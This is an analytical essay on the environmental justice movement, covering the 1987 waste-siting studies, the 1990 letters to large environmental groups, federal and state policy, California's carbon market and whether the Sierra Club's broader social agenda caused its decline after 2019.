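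There had been earlier disputes of this kind. In 1978 Robert Bullard, then a census specialist in Houston, mapped the city's landfills and incinerators to help his wife, a lawyer who was suing to stop a landfill. He found that over fifty years the city had put all its own landfills and six of its eight incinerators in mostly Black neighbourhoods, although only a quarter of the population was Black. She lost the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Eco-War Hits the Streets of the Inner City* (1991). Warren County attracted far more attention, and the protesters there had a national ally in the Commission for Racial Justice of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination with 1.7 million members.

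After the protests, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, looked at four landfills in the southeast and found that Black people were the majority around three of them. Four landfills are too few to establish a national pattern, so the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice hired a research firm to look for one. The resulting report, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), presents two studies.

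One study compared communities that had a commercial hazardous waste facility, which takes other people's waste for a fee, with communities that had none. After allowing for region and urbanisation, income and home values were associated with having a facility, but race was more strongly associated. On average, minorities made up 12% of the population in communities without a facility and 24% in communities with one. In communities with two or more facilities, or with one of the country's five largest landfills, the figure was 38%.

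The other study counted closed and abandoned toxic sites, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had listed about 20,000. Three out of five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one, but so did more than half of all Americans. The evidence of unequal treatment therefore comes mainly from the commercial facilities.

Both studies looked at a single point in time, so they could not establish whether companies had picked minority neighbourhoods or poorer people had moved in later because the housing was cheap. The commission concluded only that race had been a factor in where the facilities were. Later research on Michigan found that the neighbourhoods were already disproportionately poor and non-white when companies chose their sites. The order of events matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but less to the people who live beside the facilities.

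### What the letters charged

In early 1990, two groups wrote to the leaders of the largest environmental organisations, known as the "Group of Ten". One was the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project in New Orleans, which had started by campaigning for housing for the poor. The other was the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, whose letter of 16 March had about 100 signatories, including clergy, tribal leaders, academics and union activists. The Group of Ten included the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Its leaders first met in January 1981 to agree on common goals, according to *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time* (Delaney, 2023).

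The Albuquerque signatories told the organisations to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days and not resume until leaders from those communities made up 35 to 40% of their staff. They also told them to stop raising money there until they had held a meeting. The organisations could have met both demands without adding any programmes, and neither group of writers was mainly asking them to take up another cause.

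The large organisations already worked on toxic waste. The cover of Friends of the Earth's *Indictment* (1982), an attack on the Reagan administration that nine other groups co-signed, lists hazardous wastes and toxics alongside national parks and endangered species. But the critics thought this work ignored whose neighbourhoods received the waste. Paul Ruffins, a Black environmentalist and editor who wrote about the letters the year they were sent, argued that this had done harm. He said that since 1970 environmentalists had won rules that made disposal safer, but the country had not produced less waste. The new approved dumps, he argued, went mainly to poor Black areas of the Deep South, and stricter rules made it profitable to ship waste to poor countries.

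If Ruffins was right, the organisations had made a mistake about their own subject. Someone who measured success by how much waste went to approved sites would count the new landfills as progress, but might not after asking who lived next to them. Measuring pollution differently would correct that mistake by redefining the problem, whereas a new programme against poverty would only add a cause. Ruffins offered no figures for how much waste had moved, though, and he conceded that it might be unfair to hold environmentalists more responsible than polluters.

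Richard Moore, who directed the Albuquerque group, had a more personal reason to think the large organisations defined environmentalism wrongly. He told High Country News, a magazine about the American West, that he had asked to take part in Earth Day and the organisers had replied that his concerns were not relevant. Those concerns included contaminated groundwater, uranium mining and the smell from sewage plants. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, the organisers excluded pollution from environmentalism because of where it happened.

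Some of the letter's other complaints do not fit this argument. The signatories objected that the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a national monument in New Mexico that included 13,000 acres the people of Acoma Pueblo considered ancestral land. They also objected that the Audubon Society and others opposed sheep grazing on two wildlife areas, although a successful Chicano business depended on it, and that campaigns against pollution were closing workplaces that employed people of colour. In these disputes the environmental organisations wanted a different use of the land or valued the jobs less. They had not overlooked any victims of pollution, so a better description of the problem would not have removed the disagreement.

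### The principles of 1991

In October 1991 the Commission for Racial Justice brought activists to Washington for a four-day summit, with attendance estimates ranging from about 650 to 1,100. Participants argued that the environment was where people lived, worked, studied, played and prayed. The United Church of Christ's *30th Anniversary*, a retrospective on the summit, notes that this definition included housing, transport and workers' safety as well as toxic pollution.

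On its last day, the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit adopted 17 *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991). Several turn the charge against the large organisations into general rules that everyone should be protected from toxic waste, that victims should be compensated, and that people should take part as equal partners at every stage of decisions about their surroundings. A conservation group could accept all of these rules and still work only on environmental issues.

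A large environmental organisation would find other principles harder to accept. The summit also opposed military occupation and the destructive operations of multinational corporations, and called for a halt to experimental reproductive procedures on people of colour. The delegates saw these issues as connected because they traced both poisoned land and foreign occupation to 500 years of colonisation. People who do not accept that history of the problem will see several political causes added to an environmental one. The 1991 principles therefore both redefined the problem and set out a broad programme, and an organisation might reasonably accept the redefinition but hesitate over the programme.

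### How the organisations replied

AlterNet's *Greens Get Real* (2000) reports that the large organisations admitted to poor records of hiring and promoting minorities but denied racist motives. Ruffins cites an informal 1988 survey of eleven environmental organisations, in which minorities held 1.8% of professional jobs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, George Frampton of the Wilderness Society said that five of its 130 professional employees were from minorities, and conceded that some of the big groups had "not been much help" to people fighting toxic pollution.

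Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, said minorities rarely applied for jobs, although the club advertised in ethnic publications. Gerry Stover, a Black recruiter who worked for several of the groups, thought they made this problem worse by paying below-market salaries and expecting applicants to have volunteered in the movement first. That expectation ruled out many people who could not afford to volunteer or had done so elsewhere.

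Fischer told High Country News that the letter had irritated him at first, since he had fasted with the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez and was already trying to get grants for communities fighting toxic dumps. He thought the charges were unfair to him but fair to the club. His board was reluctant, and one member angrily told him that he was trying to turn a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Fischer used the letter to argue his side. At the summit, he and John Adams of the Natural Resources Defense Council listened to three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. In 1992, at the club's centenary, he called for a "friendly takeover" of the Sierra Club by people of colour and said that environmental justice must be its primary goal for the next hundred years.

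The change went well beyond correcting a mistake about pollution. Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, opposed it. He told High Country News that society already spends far more on human problems than on wilderness, so money the Sierra Club spends on cities is money it does not have for wild land in Utah. This is the most defensible form of the dilution objection, because DeLuca did not deny that urban pollution mattered. He thought plenty of other people would pay to deal with it, but almost nobody else would pay for wilderness.

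DeLuca's argument depends on a fixed budget, but the organisations had reason to think theirs was not fixed. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1990 that they could lose foundation grants to smaller, more diverse groups if they did not change. They also risked losing credibility abroad, where they were asking poor countries to make economic sacrifices to limit global warming. The residents of Warren County had reason to doubt the claim that other people would deal with urban pollution.

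Some of the large environmental organisations had already worked with minority communities. The Sierra Club Bulletin (1972) reports that the club and the Environmental Defense Fund joined the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, in a lawsuit against a freeway through Watts and seven other communities around Los Angeles. The freeway would have displaced 21,000 people, and a judge halted work on it until the state had studied its effects. The club did not have to change its mission to join the lawsuit, because it could object to the freeway on its usual grounds.

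### Staff, money and programmes

The Sierra Club changed the most. According to its own timeline, it set up a task force in 1991 that gave small grants to chapters working with leaders of colour, adopted an environmental justice policy in 1993 and started a programme in five low-income communities in 1999. High Country News reported that by about 2010 the programme had 12 organisers and around $1 million a year. The organisers worked at the request of communities and took part in a campaign that ended with the closure of a copper smelter in El Paso that had released lead and arsenic. No other large environmental group had a substantial environmental justice staff at the time. The Natural Resources Defense Council had moved quickly in 1990, joining a lawsuit against a toxic waste incinerator in Vernon, a mostly minority area of Los Angeles. The Albuquerque group had addressed its letter to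 the president of the National Wildlife Federation, which had an environmental justice team by 2025, according to its *Honoring the Past to Imagine the Future* (2025).

Hiring changed more slowly. In 2014, the environmental sociologist Dorceta Taylor surveyed environmental organisations, government agencies and foundations, and found that minorities made up no more than 16% of the staff or board in any of the three groups. That was many times the 1988 level, though the surveys covered different organisations. It was also less than half the share demanded in the 1990 letters, and more than a third of Americans belonged to a minority by then.

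Funding for environmental justice groups changed least. In 1990 a typical neighbourhood group had fewer than 100 members and worked out of a home or a church. Ruffins wanted the large organisations to give such groups grants, office space and mailing lists, so that minority communities would control their own organisations. Thirty years later, researchers at the New School in New York traced $1.34 billion that twelve large environmental foundations gave in the Gulf South and the Midwest in 2016 and 2017. Only about 1% went to environmental justice organisations. The sample covers two regions and two years, but many of the communities that the movement was set up to defend are in those regions.

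The environmental justice groups grew anyway. *'Freedom Buses' Roll Along Cancer Alley* (Spears, 1993) describes a December 1992 conference in New Orleans that drew more than 2,000 activists, far more than its organisers had expected. The resulting division of labour resembles the one in the movement against the death penalty, except that the large environmental organisations had nearly all the money.

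### Federal policy and what the states kept

In its 1987 study, the commission asked the president to order federal agencies to consider how their policies affected minority communities, and asked the EPA to set up an office and a national advisory council on the subject. The government did all of this within seven years. The EPA opened its office in 1992 and created the council in 1993. In February 1994 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which required each agency to identify and address any disproportionate harm its programmes did to the health or environment of minority and low-income people.

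The order gave nobody the right to sue an agency that ignored it. The United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (2007) said the EPA had failed to carry out the order and asked Congress to make it law. It found that people of colour made up 56% of those living within 3 kilometres of the country's 413 commercial hazardous waste facilities, against 30% elsewhere. The gap was larger than in the 1987 study, but the report put this down to a better method of working out who lived near a facility. The two studies therefore cannot establish whether the situation had got worse, though they make it hard to claim that the order had solved the problem.

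Congress did not act on the request. In January 2021 President Biden went further by executive order, setting a goal that 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments, in clean energy and other fields, should reach disadvantaged communities. The policy, called Justice40, left agencies to decide what counted as a benefit, so it was a looser commitment than 40% of the money. In 2022 Congress provided $3 billion for environmental and climate justice grants.

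President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The next day he revoked Clinton's, which had lasted through five presidencies, including his own first term. In March the EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices, and in July Congress took back the part of the $3 billion that the agency had not yet committed. The grants were protected by statute but lasted less than three years.

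State laws did not depend on the federal orders. Unlike Clinton's order, a 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to refuse a permit for a new incinerator, power plant or similar facility if it would add to the disproportionate burden on a poor or minority community, unless it serves a compelling public interest there. New York's 2019 climate law promised disadvantaged communities at least 35% of the benefits of the state's clean energy spending. In April 2025 Trump told the attorney general to look for ways to stop state laws on climate change and environmental justice that might be unconstitutional or conflict with federal law. Even so, most of the movement's binding rules in 2026 are at the state level.

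### The dispute over California's carbon market

California's climate policy brought the two definitions of the problem into direct conflict. In 2006 the state passed a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had both received the 1990 letter, sponsored the bill. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, then proposed to make some of the cuts through cap and trade. The state would limit total emissions and issue permits up to that limit. Firms that could cut emissions cheaply would sell their spare permits to firms that could not.

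The case for trading is that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But the same chimneys also release fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which mostly harm people nearby. Suppose a refinery beside a town can cut carbon for $30 a tonne, a cement works in the desert can do it for $10, and the state needs 100,000 tonnes of cuts from the two. If regulators make each plant do half, the cost is $2 million. If the plants can trade, the cement works makes all the cuts for $1 million and the refinery buys permits. The climate benefit is the same, but the town's air is no cleaner than before.

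Trading is an efficient policy for someone who defines the problem as climate change, but for people who suffer from pollution and define that as the problem, it leaves out half the benefit that cuts at the refinery could have brought. The law had set up an advisory committee on environmental justice, whose members opposed trading and preferred a carbon fee, but the board chose trading.

In 2009 a group of environmental justice organisations sued, led by the Association of Irritated Residents from the San Joaquin Valley, which has some of the dirtiest air in the country. In 2011 a San Francisco judge ruled that the board had not properly considered alternatives to trading. The board wrote a longer analysis, reached the same conclusion and went ahead, though it delayed companies' first obligations from 2012 to 2013 while the dispute continued. An appeal court upheld the board's climate plan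 in 2012.

The activists lost the lawsuit, but a 2012 law required the state to spend at least a quarter of its income from selling permits on projects that benefited disadvantaged communities. When legislators extended the programme in 2017, they passed a companion law on monitoring and cutting air pollution in the worst affected neighbourhoods. Environmental justice groups still opposed the extension, partly because it stopped local air districts from imposing their own carbon limits on plants in the trading scheme. The two sponsors of the 2006 law supported the extension, but the California branch of the Sierra Club, the organisation that had gone furthest in adopting environmental justice, opposed it.

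Researchers disagree about whether the activists' fears came true. In 2018 Lara Cushing and colleagues compared emissions from regulated plants in 2011 and 2012 with those in the first three years of trading. Just over half of the plants increased their greenhouse gas emissions within the state. Neighbourhoods where nearby plants' emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants rose had higher proportions of poor people and people of colour than those where emissions fell. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that emissions would have risen anyway as the economy recovered from the recession.

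Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng (2023) compared regulated plants with unregulated ones and modelled where the wind carried the pollution. They found that the gap in pollution between disadvantaged and other communities had been widening before trading began in 2013 and narrowed afterwards. Their method is better suited to isolating the effect of the market, and their results suggest that trading did not make the inequality worse overall. The activists' argument about the design still holds, because a trading scheme does not guarantee that any particular refinery will cut its emissions.

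The same objection arose nationally. Friends of the Earth had accepted the wider definition of the problem, and in 2010 its retired president, Brent Blackwelder, told High Country News that the group did not support the climate bill then before Congress because it would perpetuate "toxic hot spots".

### What each scope cost

The large organisations had lost allies they needed because of their narrower scope. The Christian Science Monitor's *Charges of racial insensitivity beset environmentalists* reported in the late 1990s that Black and Hispanic sugar-cane workers in Florida had helped to defeat measures to restore the Everglades, saying that environmentalists had ignored the effect on their jobs. Ruffins had warned in 1990 that industry groups were already using minority spokespeople to argue that environmental rules discriminated against the poor. Nobody has counted the votes lost this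 way, but a movement can hardly expect people to support wetland protection after telling them that their contaminated water is irrelevant to Earth Day.

It also led the organisations to misjudge their own success. They had campaigned on toxic waste for years without asking where it went, until a church and an Albuquerque community group made them ask. This is the strongest argument for listening to people who want to redefine a problem, and it holds even for someone who cares only about the environment.

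The wider scope cost the Sierra Club little. Twelve organisers and $1 million a year were a small part of its spending, and no wilderness campaign is known to have failed for lack of them. The problems were conflicting aims and the difficulty of knowing who speaks for a community. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council voted unanimously to declare the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups unwelcome on its land, because they had helped to close a power station that bought the tribe's coal. Many leaders of the campaign against coal were also Hopi or Navajo, so the Sierra Club could not decide whom to support simply by promising to support the community.

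The wider definition may also have made environmental policy a clearer political target. Trump revoked Clinton's order in a document aimed mainly at diversity programmes, which suggests that his officials saw environmental justice as a policy about race. A narrower movement would probably not have escaped, though, since the same administration also began repealing climate rules that had nothing to do with race. Some activists worry about the opposite danger, including Rogers-Wright (2025), who argues in *Basis for Climate and Environmental Liberation* that elites are taking over a movement that began with radical protest.

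On balance the correction was worth making, and most of its downsides came from disagreements that predated the letters. The Hopi would have wanted to sell coal, and people near refineries would have wanted cleaner air, whatever the Sierra Club's mission statement said. There is much less evidence on a full change of mission, because the large organisations mostly did not attempt one. They accepted the argument, hired some staff and kept most of their money where it had been.

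## Did the Sierra Club decline because it took on more causes?

The environmental justice programme had been a small part of the Sierra Club's work, but after 2017 the club's leaders publicly took up policing, reproductive rights, immigration and other causes. In *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, published in the New York Times in November 2025, Fahrenthold and Brown blamed this wider agenda for the club's troubles and described an organisation weakened and divided just as the Trump administration was dismantling environmental protections.

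### What the Times reported

The article's most repeated figure is that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. It comes from internal documents that track people the club called "champions", of whom 1.5 million remained in August 2025. This count includes casual supporters as well as people who pay dues, according to passages of the article quoted in *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet. The number of dues-paying members had fallen by 27% since the start of 2021.

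Loren Blackford, who became executive director in September 2025, disputes the comparison in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* (2025). Blackford says the club has changed how it counts membership and now has 3.38 million members and supporters, including its active email lists. The two totals measure different things. People can join an email list for free and stay on it without noticing, so the fall in dues-paying members is better evidence of lost support. The club also said that it cut back on recruiting casual supporters in 2023, but most of the decline had already happened by then.

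The $40 million deficit was a projection that Ben Jealous, who became executive director in 2023, had mentioned publicly in April of that year. *Green groups are laying off staff. What gives?* (Bravender, 2023) quotes him saying that he inherited an annualised deficit of that size and a hiring freeze. He then oversaw three rounds of layoffs, which removed about 10% of the staff, according to The Independent's *A former Sierra Club Foundation director sues over internal racism*.

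The reporters cite federal campaign finance records, which list $3.6 million in political donations by the club in the 2020 campaign and none in 2024. Blackford replies that the club spent $1.5 million in the 2024 cycle. Both may be right, since a group can spend money on an election without donating to anyone.

The Times also obtained a late 2020 survey in which dues-paying members ranked climate change first among the club's priorities, while racism tied for last. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper that summarised the investigation, adds that more than half worried that the club's shift would detract from protecting the environment and alienate conservatives.

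### What the club added, and why

Michael Brune, then the club's executive director, argued for the wider agenda in *To Change Everything, It Takes Everyone* (2017). He acknowledged that people were asking whether supporting Black Lives Matter or Planned Parenthood, a provider of abortions and other reproductive health care, made the club less effective on the environment. He answered that ignoring such issues would make its mission far more difficult, if not impossible.

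Brune argued partly that environmental and social problems share causes. He said that companies dump coal waste in streams for the same reason that they pay poverty wages, and that polluters benefit when people of colour cannot vote. These are claims about how environmental damage happens, so they partly redefine the problem. His other reason was political. He wrote that the club belonged to a network of progressive groups and would be stronger if it supported its natural allies and resisted Trump with them.

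The political reason explains more of what followed. In 2018, according to Deseret News, the club issued an "equity language guide" that warned employees against using words such as "vibrant" and "hardworking". In 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, the club called for reparations for slavery and for defunding the police. That July, Brune publicly condemned racist remarks by John Muir, the club's founder. Aaron Mair, who had been the club's first Black board president, wrote an article defending Muir. The club refused to publish it, and censured him when he published it elsewhere in 2021.

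Some of these steps burden the club more than others. A statement on reparations takes little staff time but may drive away members who disagree with it. A language guide changes daily life for employees and volunteers without helping any ally win anything. A former leader of the club's outings, commenting on the Legal Planet post, complained that in 2020 volunteers had to get national approval for any communication and open it with a preamble on racial injustice that was often longer than the message. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a burden that a list of the club's causes would not show.

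Blackford defends the agenda on more practical grounds than Brune did. She told Semafor (McDonnell 2026, *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*) that most coal plants and other polluting industries are in low-income communities and communities of colour. She also said that chapters across the country let the club establish standing, the right to bring a case, in almost any court, and that it needs good relations with many kinds of people to keep those chapters going. This is a strong argument for having varied members and allies, but a weaker one for taking a position on reparations, which people in a coal town may also disagree about.

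By 2020 the Sierra Club's leaders had gone well beyond what environmental justice activists asked for in 1990, so some objections to the club's wider agenda do not apply to the correction those activists sought.

### Where the money went

The club's tax filings, published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, do not suggest that it is running out of donors. The filings of its charitable arm, in ProPublica's *Sierra Club Foundation*, look worse. The Foundation raises tax-deductible gifts and passes most of the money to the club, so the two organisations' incomes overlap and should not be added together. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Sierra Club* lists one grant of $94 million from the Foundation to the club.

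| Year | Club revenue | Club salaries, excluding executives | Contributions to the Foundation | Foundation surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $116.0m | $44.3m | $71.9m | +$10.5m |
| 2017 | $141.4m | $49.3m | $68.5m | −$1.4m |
| 2018 | $143.7m | $50.5m | $100.7m | +$20.2m |
| 2019 | $156.7m | $63.3m | $115.8m | +$26.6m |
| 2020 | $152.3m | $73.9m | $92.4m | +$1.3m |
| 2021 | $152.1m | $74.9m | $100.5m | +$9.6m |
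| 2022 | $167.5m | $80.2m | $83.4m | −$25.7m |
| 2023 | $173.4m | $84.4m | $85.5m | −$24.4m |

Between 2016 and 2023 the club's revenue rose by half, but its salary bill rose by 91%. Contributions to the Foundation fell by about a quarter from their 2019 peak. In 2022 and 2023 the Foundation ran deficits totaling $50 million, slightly more than the $47 million it had put aside in 2018 and 2019. The club had hired permanent staff during a fundraising boom, and the Foundation's savings helped pay for them once the boom ended.

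Blackford says 2019 is a misleading base year, because accounting rules require an organisation to record a gift in full when it arrives, even if it will spend the money over several years. The club had just run a successful capital campaign. She is right that this exaggerates both the peak and the later deficits. She also says the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. But according to the club's filings, contributions grew by about 20% over those years while US consumer prices rose by about 28%, so in real terms it was raising slightly less money to pay for far more staff.

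The Times attributed the doubling of the Sierra Club's labour costs between 2016 and 2024 to higher salaries, health care and extra hiring. Taking on more causes was not the main reason for the increase. The Times also reported that a 2019 budget assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to a "national equity investment". Jim Dougherty, a board member, complained that only two were working on Trump's attempt to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. No other board member agreed with him, and the budget passed.

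The Times noted that most of the 108 were existing staff with changed responsibilities. Blackford says the club never had 108 people working only on equity, which is consistent with the budget, since 432 people each spending a quarter of their time on equity also add up to 108. But the change still reduced the club's focus. The club had roughly 800 employees under Jealous in 2023, and if the number was similar in 2019, the leadership had planned to put more than an eighth of staff time into equity. Some of that time would have gone to environmental work with poorer communities, so not all of it was lost to the original mission.

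### Would the supporters have left anyway?

Environmental groups raise more money when they have a frightening opponent in the White House. Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club from 1992 to 2010, told the energy and environmental policy outlet E&E News that small donations used to fall whenever the government seemed sympathetic. Kieran Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity said that after Trump's first term, income fell back to its old level at groups that had hired during the surge, but their costs did not. The Sierra Club's accounts closely fit this pattern.

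Other organisations got into trouble at the same time. Defenders of Wildlife, which has a much narrower mission, announced layoffs a week after the Sierra Club did in 2023. The Natural Resources Defense Council laid off dozens of people that September, and the Environmental Defense Fund offered buyouts in November. Income also fell because large donors moved on after Congress passed the 2022 climate law, according to Bravender's *Green groups close out a rough year* (2023).

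The comparison shows that a large environmental organisation could have had a budget crisis in 2023 without the Sierra Club's agenda. It doesn't show whether the Sierra Club lost more supporters than the others. Layoffs are a poor measure of support because they also depend on how much each organisation had overhired. Published membership totals would be hard to compare too, because each group counts its members differently.

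Keeping the old scope did not always prevent internal conflict either. In 2023 the National Audubon Society refused to drop the name of John James Audubon, a bird artist who enslaved people. Its leaders argued that this was best for its mission of protecting birds. Three board members resigned, and many staff were furious.

Most of the loss of supporters came before Jealous arrived, so leadership conflict explains it poorly. The conflict does help to explain why the club was in such a bad state in 2025. Jealous clashed with the union and local chapters, and staff accused him of harassment and bullying. The board voted unanimously to fire him in August 2025, and he calls the firing racial retaliation. Pedro da Silva is suing the Foundation, his former employer, alleging that it fired him after he complained of discrimination. The Foundation denies this. People on both sides of the dispute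 over the agenda have accused the organisation of treating staff badly, and a narrower mission would not have settled most of those complaints.

The timing of the decline is not enough to separate the effect of the broader agenda from the effect of Trump's defeat. The number of supporters peaked two years after Brune's statement, so the early broadening did no visible harm, though anger at Trump may have hidden some. The club took its most divisive positions in 2020, and Trump left office in January 2021. Someone who cancelled a membership that spring might have been offended by the call to defund the police or felt that the emergency was over.

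The member survey is the best evidence that the agenda itself drove people away. It predates most of the fall in dues-paying members, and members described their fears before anyone had to explain the decline. But members who rank racism last may still be happy for the club to oppose it, and those who worried did not necessarily leave. Deseret News found a reader who did feel driven out, a Wisconsin hunter who opposes abortion and admires Muir. Fahrenthold replied to him that the shift, made in the name of broadening the club, had narrowed its coalition.

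Taking on more causes plausibly led to the club's decline, because Brune's new causes appealed mainly to progressives, most of whom already supported environmental protection, and gave conservative conservationists a reason to leave. Brune could answer that he was seeking organisations as allies, and that a labour union or civil rights group can lend the club its influence without adding members. Nobody has measured how much influence the club gained this way.

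The club's financial crisis came mainly from overspending after a temporary boom, and it would probably have lost many supporters after 2020 whatever its agenda. The wider agenda took staff time from the club's original work and probably drove some conservatives and moderates away. The 60% figure doesn't measure that effect, because it includes everyone who left for any reason.

### The immigration votes of 1998 and 2004

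The club had fought over its scope before, with the sides reversed. In the 1990s, some members argued that immigration was an environmental issue because it increased the American population, and so the demand for land, water and energy. In 1996 the board decided to take no position on immigration levels. Opponents of the decision forced a referendum in 1998, and about 60% of voters chose to stay neutral.

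In 2004 several people who wanted lower immigration, including former Colorado governor Richard Lamm, ran for the Sierra Club's board, and all of them lost. About 22% of members voted, almost three times the turnout of the previous election and the highest in three decades. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial "Sierra Club Back to Basics" interpreted the result as a vote to keep to the club's original mission.

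The vote was probably also about immigration itself. In 2013 the board endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, abandoning the neutrality that members had defended, without setting off a comparable revolt. This suggests that members had objected to restriction in particular, not only to taking on another subject. The club also had a financial reason to prefer neutrality to restriction. David Gelbaum, who gave it more than $100 million, told a Los Angeles Times reporter in 2004 that he had warned Pope in the mid-1990s that he would stop giving if the club ever came out against immigration.

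The 2004 vote also shows that members could stop a change of scope if enough of them cared, and they had the same power after 2017. In 2022 members elected Mair, who had got onto the ballot by petition the year after the club censured him, according to the Sierra Club's *National Board Election* (2022). But only 52,924 people voted, and three of the five seats went to candidates chosen by the nominating committee. The members most opposed to the new agenda may already have left, so the elections may understate the opposition.

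### Fridays for Future and Gaza

The German branch of Fridays for Future, the school strike movement Greta Thunberg started, tried to keep out a wider agenda. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began bombing Gaza, a post on the movement's international Instagram account accused Israel of genocide and Western media of brainwashing their audiences. The German branch said the post did not represent its views. Luisa Neubauer, its best-known activist, also criticised Thunberg for saying too little about the Israeli victims.

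By the organisers' own counts, about 1.4 million people joined the German climate strikes in September 2019, 250,000 in September 2023 and 75,000 in September 2024. Turnout fell steeply after the split, but it had already dropped by more than 80% before the first posts about Gaza. It is impossible to tell from these counts whether people stayed away because of the international account, because the German group had disowned it, or because they had lost interest in climate strikes.

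### The club's position in 2026

Blackford has kept the wider agenda. She told Semafor in February 2026 that she did not intend to retreat from social justice issues and that the club had not become distracted. She also said membership was rising again, but gave no figure. That month the club and other groups sued the Environmental Protection Agency for scrapping the legal basis of federal limits on greenhouse gases. The club also still campaigns to close coal plants one by one. *We the People* (2026), a column in the autumn issue of the club's Sierra Magazine, covers its history of defending both public lands and democracy.

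The Sierra Club's income has not collapsed. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers only January to June 2025 because the club changed its accounting year, lists gross receipts of $93.8 million. That is more than half of its $169 million revenue for all of 2024, although gross receipts are a slightly larger measure than revenue. But neither the club nor Friends of the Earth has had a surge in donations like the one that followed Trump's first election. Friends of the Earth's president reported an 11% fall in individual donations in 2025 in E&E News' *Enviros are reeling in Trump’s ‘scorched-earth’ second term*, and partly blamed fatigue after eight years of fundraising against Trump.

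According to Sierra Club's *Board of Directors Election 2026* (2026), the club sent out 548,072 ballots in its spring election, a rough guide to the number of dues-paying members, and 41,285 people returned valid ones. Turnout was 7.5%, about a third of the 2004 level. The nominating committee had picked all seven candidates, and nobody ran by petition to change the club's direction.

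## Did broad climate programmes do better in politics than narrow ones?

The Sierra Club's board could vote to take on more causes, but campaigners who want a climate law have to persuade legislators or voters, who can reject a whole proposal because of one part. American climate campaigners and their allies in Congress tried a narrow bill in 2009, a very broad programme in 2019 and a more modest package in 2022. Only the 2022 package became law, and Congress repealed much of it three years later.

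### The cap-and-trade bill

The 2009 bill would have created a national version of the cap-and-trade scheme California was then designing. Its supporters expected some Republican votes because the idea relied on markets and because John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, had sponsored similar bills. According to *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), large companies and environmental organisations prepared by forming the US Climate Action Partnership. Its members paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate details such as which industries would get free permits.

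The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings. In July 2010 the Democratic leader in the Senate gave up on passing it, because no version could get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. No Republican senator supported any version, and McCain had dropped out of the effort too.

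Skocpol blames the way the partnership bargained. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside it while also belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental organisations could not attack the partnership's deals without causing it to collapse, so they kept making concessions on free permits. They also had few organised supporters outside Washington. An allied campaign spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate, but its advertisements promised better jobs and less pollution without explaining the bill. In May 2009 only 24% of people in a national poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

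Skocpol compares this with the campaign for health reform, which Congress debated at the same time. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, community groups and consumer groups, asked each member of its steering committee for two staff and half a million dollars in resources. After the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, its local groups pressed House members to pass the bill, and the Affordable Care Act became law in March.

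The comparison supports recruiting organised allies but not adding demands, because the health bill also dealt with one subject. Climate campaigners could also have offered voters something concrete while keeping to climate. For example, one Senate proposal would have returned the revenue from a carbon charge to citizens as an annual dividend, but it came late and had no national coalition behind it.

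A mass base might still not have been enough. Skocpol accepts that the failure was unsurprising given the 60-vote rule and the number of Democrats from states that depended on coal and oil. *Beyond baby steps*, a reply in the environmental magazine Grist, questioned whether passing a bill was the right test. It argued that partial reform helps people who need health insurance, but a small carbon price may come too late to limit warming much.

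### The Green New Deal

In February 2019, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a far broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 109* (2019). As a resolution, it would have set goals without creating programmes or spending money. On climate, it called for a ten-year national mobilisation to get all the country's power from clean sources, upgrade its buildings and overhaul its transport. It also called for a guaranteed job with a family-sustaining wage, high-quality health care and affordable housing for everyone.

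In the resolution's preamble, the sponsors described climate change, stagnant wages and falling life expectancy as related crises, and argued that pollution had made existing racial and economic injustices worse. They pointed to the New Deal and the mobilisation for the Second World War as federal programmes that had built a large middle class but excluded many poor and minority communities. The resolution partly redefines the climate problem and partly adds demands to it. The job guarantee is fairly directly connected to climate policy, since coal miners lose their jobs when mines close. Health care is connected too, because many Americans get their insurance through their employer. But the resolution promised both to everybody, including the great majority who would never lose a job because of climate policy.

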